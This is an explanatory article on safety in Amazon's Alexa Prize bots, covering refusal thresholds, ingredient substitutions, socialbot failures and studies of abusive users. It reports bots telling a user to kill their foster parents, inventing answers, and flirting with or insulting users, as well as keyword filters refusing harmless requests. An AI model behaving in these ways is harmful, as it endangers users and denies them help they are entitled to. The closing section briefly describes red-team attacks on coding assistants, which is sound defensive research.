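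Declining the cake request protects nobody and probably earns the bot a bad rating. Keyword lists easily make this mistake. A list that contains "bomb" would also stop a user who wants to make hot chocolate bombs, a popular dessert, and under TacoBot's procedure that match would have ended the session. A false alarm for professional advice would have been much less disruptive, because TacoBot only suggested another task.

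The light switch is the hardest case. Many people do this job themselves, and a user the bot turns away can quickly find instructions online, perhaps worse ones. But a bot can't see whether the power is off, and a mistake can kill. Since the rules required teams to decline tasks that could cause harm, declining was the safer choice for a team, even where a sensible friend might have helped.

The request for the honey drink easily passes the domain check and contains no alarming words. Only the phrase "for a cough" makes it a request for a treatment. If the bot wrongly accepts, a parent may give the drink to a baby under one, for whom honey is dangerous, whereas an adult who is wrongly declined misses a pleasant drink. The bot could also offer the recipe without claiming that it helps a cough and warn against giving it to babies, but this takes a more careful response than accepting or declining.

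A team can put this trade-off into a simple rule. Let $p$ be the probability that a request is harmful, $A$ the cost of accepting a harmful request and $D$ the cost of declining a harmless one. Declining is the better choice when

$$p > \frac{D}{A+D}$$

If accepting a harmful request is 99 times as bad as declining a harmless one, the bot should decline whenever the probability $p$ that the request is harmful exceeds 1%. The ratio is far higher for electrical work than for baking a cake, so a single threshold for all requests will be too strict for one or too lax for the other. The rule also needs realistic probabilities, which a classifier that does much worse on live traffic than on its own test set probably doesn't give.

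Amazon gave teams reasons to avoid both helping with dangerous tasks and refusing too many requests. *Alexa Prize TaskBot Challenge*, a 2021 briefing for applicants, includes a model refusal. When a user asks for help building a bomb, the bot replies that it can't assist with illegal or dangerous activities, invites the user to come back for help with a cake or a repair, and says goodbye. Alexa then asks the user to rate the taskbot's helpfulness from 1 to 5. A user who has just been refused has little reason to answer 5, so a correct refusal could lower the bot's average. The briefing also states that Amazon would break ties in ratings by the share of task requests each bot accepted. This was a weak incentive because exact ties are rare, but it shows that Amazon counted excessive refusal as a fault. Because the share is calculated from all requests, refusing to help build a bomb would also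 count against a bot.

### Steps, answers and substitutions

An approved task can still raise safety problems once the bot starts it. A cake recipe, for example, involves a hot oven, raw eggs and perhaps nuts, and the user can ask questions that the recipe doesn't answer.

Gottardi and colleagues publish a sample conversation between a finalist taskbot and an Amazon employee who wants to make rolled ice cream. When the user says they don't like heavy cream, the bot suggests replacing each cup with three quarters of a cup of milk and a quarter of a cup of margarine, and then tells the user to melt butter. Before the first step, it advises care with tools and equipment and adds "Remember, safety first!" It then tells the user to whisk the heavy cream, despite having suggested a substitute.

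Nothing went wrong here, because the user only disliked cream. But suppose the user had a milk allergy. The substitute contains milk, butter is a milk product, and the recipe also calls for sweetened condensed milk. The safety reminder would not have helped, because it is about equipment. To handle an allergy, the bot would have to ask why the user wants a substitute, check the whole ingredient list against the answer, and change the later steps to match.

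TacoBot had some safeguards against unsafe substitutions. When a user searched for a recipe, it asked about dietary needs, such as avoiding nuts, and it took its substitutions from a collected data set covering 200 common ingredients. Collected substitutions are less likely to be absurd than ones a model generates, but whether a substitute is safe depends on the user and the step. To protect someone with an allergy, a bot has to check every replacement it proposes against the user's dietary needs. In Amazon's 2021 briefing, a sample taskbot suggests lining a cake pan with aluminium foil instead of parchment paper. Foil is fine in the oven, which the sample recipe uses, but it can cause a fire in a microwave.

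Teams also restricted how their bots answered questions. TacoBot's first question-answering model sometimes invented answers. When a user who was growing nuts asked where to buy peanut seeds and soil, it replied that peanuts were sold "at my local stores". The team replaced it with a model that could only copy a passage from the instructions or give no answer. They trained this model on 5,183 question-and-answer pairs written by students, including 752 questions that the text didn't answer. The unanswerable questions are valuable for safety because a model trained without them tends to pick the closest passage, even if it is irrelevant.

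GRILLBot allowed slightly more freedom. For questions about ingredients, steps or the task, its model could use only words from the recipe, the user's question and a short approved list that allowed yes-or-no answers. This prevented the model from introducing an ingredient that nobody had mentioned, but its answers could still be wrong. For example, it could answer "yes" if a user asked whether chicken can stay on the counter overnight.

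By the second contest, Glasgow's team had moved to larger generative models. Fischer, Tecklenburg and colleagues (2023), in *GRILLBot-v2*, used one model, FLAN-T5, for questions that the recipe could answer and another, Alpaca 7B, for open-ended ones. They checked Alpaca's replies for "sensibility and appropriateness" before the bot spoke them, but don't explain how. On a test of 200 questions, human annotators accepted 89% of FLAN-T5's answers to the first kind and about 93% of Alpaca's to the second. (The 94% in the paper's abstract is Alpaca's score on the first kind, which FLAN-T5 handled in the live bot.)

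The annotators judged relevance, using an answer from ChatGPT as a guide, so these scores don't measure safety. One test question is about how to tell when small burger patties are cooked, and a relevant but wrong answer could make someone ill. Alpaca's suggested toppings for profiteroles include nut butter, which is fine for most people but dangerous for a user with a nut allergy. The prompt contained no information about the user's allergies.

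Other teams avoided using generated text where they considered it risky. Purdue University's BoilerBot didn't use large language models for factual answers because the models might make things up. Mo and colleagues also avoided having ChatGPT or similar models answer users directly, but their stated reason was to keep user data from outside companies.

Whole recipes written by a model need the most checking. Fischer and colleagues used ChatGPT to generate tasks for American holidays, and people reviewed every task and image before the bot offered it. The TWIZ bot, from NOVA University in Lisbon, asked users which ingredients they had and used the language model Vicuna to write a recipe during the conversation if no existing one matched. Users enjoyed this, according to Agichtein and colleagues, but no person could review the recipe before the user started cooking. Such a bot needs automatic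 checks on cooking times, temperatures and allergens, because a classifier that checks only the user's request can't detect problems in the recipe.

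## What happened when the public used the bots

The best-documented failures came from text that bots had taken from the internet. In 2017 a socialbot told an Alexa user, "Kill your foster parents." The user complained in a review on Amazon's website, but the incident drew little notice until Reuters reported it in December 2018. *'Kill your foster parents'* (Dastin, 2018) reports that an investigation found the bot had quoted a Reddit post without its context.

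Dastin doesn't report which checks the reply went through. It contains no swear word, and a team could hardly ban "kill" from a bot that talks about films and the news. A filter would have had to detect that the reply urges someone to commit violence. Amazon had published no classifier results for some categories, including violence. Its monitor could take a bot offline only after the user had heard the reply.

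### Other failures and their causes

Heriot-Watt's bot developed what Dastin calls a nasty personality when the team trained it on Reddit comments. The team added guardrails to keep it away from risky subjects, but the bot still recited the Wikipedia entry for masturbation to a customer. The guardrails failed to block an unsuitable topic, and abusive source text had little to do with this failure because Wikipedia is a much cleaner source than Reddit.

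Another bot described sexual intercourse using words such as "deeper", which are harmless on their own, so a word list could not catch the passage. Amazon's limit on sex as a topic should have excluded it whatever its wording, but software can enforce that limit only if it recognises the topic. A person familiar with the incident told Reuters that catching such a passage with machine learning was "almost impossible". That was too pessimistic, since current language models do it easily, but the filters of 2017 were much weaker. Reuters also mentions a discourse on dog defecation but doesn't explain what caused it.

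The Verge's June 2018 article on the contest quotes Elizabeth Clark of Sounding Board, the University of Washington team that won in 2017, on a milder example. Around the holidays, many users wanted to talk about Santa Claus, and the bot's material included the Reddit joke about "the most elaborate lie ever told", which Amazon later used to test its filters. Clark pointed out that many people who want to talk about Santa are children. The mistake happened even though, according to GeekWire, the team had spent a lot of time programming the bot to filter out inappropriate content. The joke is fine for most adults, but a filter that treats all users alike must either block it for everyone or let children hear it.

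Some teams in the next contest avoided Reddit. The Fantom team, from Sweden's Royal Institute of Technology, paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to write replies. The Eve team had found a bot trained on Reddit too "confrontational" and collected conversations from fellow students instead. Both methods gave the teams more control over tone but supplied much less text than Reddit.

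Amazon declined to discuss the individual incidents with Reuters. Rohit Prasad, then head scientist for Alexa's AI, said the company couldn't foresee every problem because sensitivities change over time, and added, "We are mostly reacting at this stage". Changing sensitivities may explain an awkward remark about a recent event, but they hardly explain a bot telling someone to kill their foster parents. More convincingly, another source told Reuters that Amazon accepted the risk of public blunders because live use would improve Alexa faster. Three people also told Reuters that Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, had occasionally ordered staff to shut down a bot.

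According to Reuters, Amazon also discovered in July 2018 that a hacker in China had compromised a digital key to one student bot. The key could have unlocked transcripts of the bot's conversations, which did not include users' names. Amazon disabled the bot and made the students rebuild it with better security. The company said the incident had not affected its internal systems or any data that could identify customers.

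### How often the bots failed

Amazon said at least twice that offensive replies were uncommon. Ram and colleagues wrote that the frequency of these replies "remained low" during the 2017 contest, and in 2018 Amazon told Reuters that they were "quite rare", given that millions of customers had used the bots. Neither statement includes a count or a rate.

Users spent more than 40,000 hours talking to the bots in 2017 and more than 60,000 in 2018. The three finalists alone had 1.7 million conversations from August to November 2018. Khatri and colleagues give an average of 14.6 turns per conversation for that year, so the finalists gave roughly 25 million replies, if each turn contained one. Amazon could have described a rate of one offensive reply in a million, or one in 10,000, as low, but users would have heard about 25 offensive replies at the first rate and about 2,500 at the second.

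Dividing the incidents in the Reuters report by 1.7 million would not give a useful rate, because the foster-parents reply came from the previous year's contest and journalists learn of only some failures. The first of Amazon's statements probably does not cover the Santa joke either, because Ram and colleagues describe the contest only up to mid-November 2017.

A low count could also be partly due to gaps in Amazon's 2017 monitor. Complaints reveal some of the cases it missed, but most users who hear something unpleasant probably just say "stop" and don't complain.

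Amazon had the material for a much better estimate. For the 2017 response error rate, annotators checked hundreds of thousands of randomly chosen exchanges, but the rate lumps inappropriate replies together with other errors. In 2018 annotators graded replies on a five-step scale, and the lowest grade combined sensitive replies with incomprehensible ones. Counting the inappropriate replies separately would have given a rate. Even if annotators had read 300,000 random replies and found none offensive, that would have shown, with 95% confidence, that the true rate was below about one in 100,000.

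To judge Amazon's claim, an outsider would need to know the size of such a sample and how many offensive replies it contained, graded by severity. The annotators would also need to see the user's preceding remark. It would help to know how often Amazon took bots offline for offensive content rather than for crashes. "Rare" may well be true, but nobody outside Amazon can check it without these figures.

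### Users who abused the bots

Users often abused the bots, although estimates differ. Cercas Curry and Rieser (2018) estimated in *#MeToo* that users had made sexually explicit remarks in about 4% of 360,000 conversations from the contest. In *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents* (2019), they found abuse in about 5% of 600,000 conversations. Both figures rely on keyword spotting, which probably missed some abuse. Li, Soylu and Manning (2021), in *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents’ Response Strategies against Offensive Users*, found some offensiveness in more than 10% of conversations, but they studied a later bot and used a broader category. Even at 4%, the three finalists of 2018 would have had about 68,000 conversations with sexually explicit remarks in four months.

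The severity and type of the abuse surprised the Heriot-Watt team, according to the New Statesman. *ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021) examines abuse in 6,837 user remarks collected from three systems: Alana v2, Heriot-Watt's 2018 socialbot; CarbonBot, which tries to sell carbon offsets to air travellers; and an online version of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitates a psychotherapist. Eight gender studies students gave the remarks 20,710 ratings, on a scale from friendly to strongly abusive.

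Raters judged Alana's users to be abusive in about 27% of ratings. This isn't the rate in ordinary traffic, because the researchers deliberately sampled many conversations that contained offensive keywords. Across the three systems, users aimed 92% of the abuse at the bot itself. Sexual harassment made up about 40% of the abuse, sexism 19% and insults to the bot's intelligence 12%. Alana, which had a female name and voice, received more sexual and sexist abuse than the other two. Its gender may be the reason, but Alana was also the only one that users spoke to aloud, and the ELIZA conversations were more than ten years older.

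The researchers also tested software for detecting abuse. A keyword filter that combined Amazon's list with a public list of hate terms had a macro-F1 of 55 out of 100. A BERT model trained on the new data reached 89, but one trained on tweets scored only 38, so training on the wrong kind of text can be worse than using a word list. Grading severity was much harder than detecting abuse. The best model scored about 50 on the raters' combined labels, and the raters agreed only moderately with each other. A bot that matches its reply to the severity of the abuse would therefore often choose the wrong reply.

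### Which replies people approved of

The 2018 study tested how existing systems respond to sexual harassment. Cercas Curry and Rieser condensed real remarks from users into 35 prompts, ranging from questions about the bot's gender to demands for sex. They sent these to commercial assistants (including Alexa), older rule-based chatbots and models trained on conversations, then sorted the 689 replies by type. The commercial assistants mostly avoided answering, for instance by saying they didn't know or offering search results. The trained models were often incoherent, and sometimes flirted or insulted the user back.

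The researchers trained one of these models themselves, on 20,000 pairs of Reddit remarks from which they had filtered profanity. When asked a crude question about its body, it replied, "How about you ask me?" The reply is flirtatious only in response to that question. Cercas Curry and Rieser concluded that biased data wasn't to blame. One small model trained on data filtered for swear words is weak evidence for so general a claim, but it illustrates why a team can't rely on cleaning its source text.

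In their 2019 study, the researchers collected 2,441 replies to 109 prompts to find out which replies people consider appropriate. They had 472 crowd workers rate samples of the replies on whether they would be acceptable behaviour in a work environment, then converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Polite refusal scored highest at 0.480, followed by no answer at 0.445. Flirting and insulting the user back scored lowest, at about 0.34.

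These differences are small compared with the spread of ratings within each type of reply, and the replies in the middle of the ranking scored nearly the same. The preferred reply also depended on the remark. After sexual demands, raters slightly preferred an evasive answer to a polite refusal. They rated a rebuke higher after an insult than after other remarks. Among the 190 raters with usable age data, those aged 45 and over rated jokes 0.308, while the younger groups rated them about 0.43 to 0.45. Joking is therefore risky, because a bot can't see a user's age.

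The raters judged other people's conversations by office standards, so their ratings don't show whether an abusive user at home would stop, which Cercas Curry and Rieser considered the more important test.

### Which replies stopped the abuse

Li and colleagues tested strategies for responding to offensive users with Stanford's bot from May 23 to August 23, 2020. When a user said something overtly offensive, the bot chose one strategy for the rest of the conversation and picked a scripted reply that fitted it. The researchers measured the share of conversations in which the user offended again. They recorded 13,276 offensive conversations, although the groups in their results add up to 11,474.

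The table compares their results with the crowd ratings from 2019. The categories match only roughly. In the crowd study, for instance, "changing the subject" included replies that turned the conversation back on the user, such as "Why do you ask?"

| Reply | Crowd rating, 2019 | User offended again, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 0.445 | Not tested |
| Polite refusal | 0.480 | 91.8% |
| Changing the subject | 0.414 | 46.6%, after a polite refusal |
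| Rebuke | 0.423 | 47.1%, with a new topic |
| Sympathy with the user's wish | Not rated | 43.2%, with a new topic |
| Asking why | Not rated separately | 95.2% |

After a plain refusal such as "I'd rather not talk about that", the response raters had liked best, nearly all users offended again, usually in their next turn. Adding a question such as "So, who's your favorite musician?" halved the rate of repeat offences. Users who stopped offending after this question stayed for another 13.5 turns on average, compared with about one turn for those who stopped after a plain refusal. The question therefore reduced offences even though longer conversations gave users more chances to offend.

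Part of the explanation may be that a question about music gives the user something else to answer, while a bare refusal leaves only the offensive subject to talk about. Asking "Why did you say that?" also keeps the conversation on the offence, and many users repeated themselves.

The test doesn't show whether a rebuke works on its own, because Li and colleagues always combined it with a new topic. That combination did about as well as a polite refusal. The researchers also didn't test silence, so the evidence on ignoring abuse comes only from raters. Sympathy reduced repeat offences by 3.5 percentage points more than refusal and a new topic, but this difference would not be statistically significant after the usual correction for multiple comparisons. The sympathetic script was also questionable, because in it the bot said it would talk about the subject if it could and apologised for disappointing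 users.

Li and colleagues recommend using the user's name as well, since repeat offences fell to 40.6% when the bot combined the name with a refusal and a new topic. This is weaker evidence, because the bot could use a name only if the user had given one, and people who introduce themselves may be more cooperative anyway. An earlier test by Stanford's team, in *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020), suggested that adding the name made a plain refusal more effective but made asking users why they said something offensive less effective. In the later test, the name made little difference to either response.

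The software that counted repeat offences was deliberately broad, and about one in six of the remarks it flagged was harmless. These false positives probably inflated the rates in every group, but are unlikely to explain a gap of 45 percentage points. The measurement also ended with the conversation, which is a bigger limitation because a user who moved on to music might have been just as abusive the next day, or to another bot.

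A reply that reduces abuse can also still be a bad one. Li and colleagues warn that when a female-voiced assistant politely changes the subject, it may suggest that harassment has no consequences. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021) likewise cautions against judging replies by repeat offences alone. On the present evidence, a brief objection followed by a new topic seems the best compromise, because it did about as well as polite avoidance with a new topic and also tells the user that the remark was unacceptable.

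### Children and users in distress

Little was published about how the bots affected children or people in distress. The Santa Claus story suggests that many children used them, but Clark didn't say how many did or how many heard the joke. Dastin didn't give the age of the user who heard the remark about foster parents. Li and colleagues note that contest rules barred teams from collecting users' age or gender. The ban protected privacy but prevented teams from comparing how often children and adults heard unsuitable replies.

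The studies of abuse have the same gap. The ConvAbuse raters generally assumed that a user was a white heterosexual man unless the conversation suggested otherwise. Some of those users may have been children trying out rude words, who could respond quite differently from adults to a rebuke or a question about music.

There is even less evidence about users in distress. Amazon's labelled sample of taskbot requests included only one about suicide, and the studies of socialbot replies dealt with offensive users, so their main finding shouldn't be applied to people in distress. Someone who mentions self-harm needs the helpline that Amazon required taskbots to provide, and a cheerful change of subject could do harm. A team could have tested its bot's response with scripted conversations before release, without collecting anyone's age or waiting for a real emergency.

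### The Amazon Nova AI Challenge

Amazon's 2025 university contest, the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, used automated opponents instead of public users. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025) describes five teams that built AI coding assistants and five that built software to try to make those assistants write malicious or insecure code. Amazon ranked the defending teams by how often their models resisted these attacks, after checking that the models were still useful. The Alexa Prize rules, by contrast, treated safe conduct mainly as a condition for staying in the contest.
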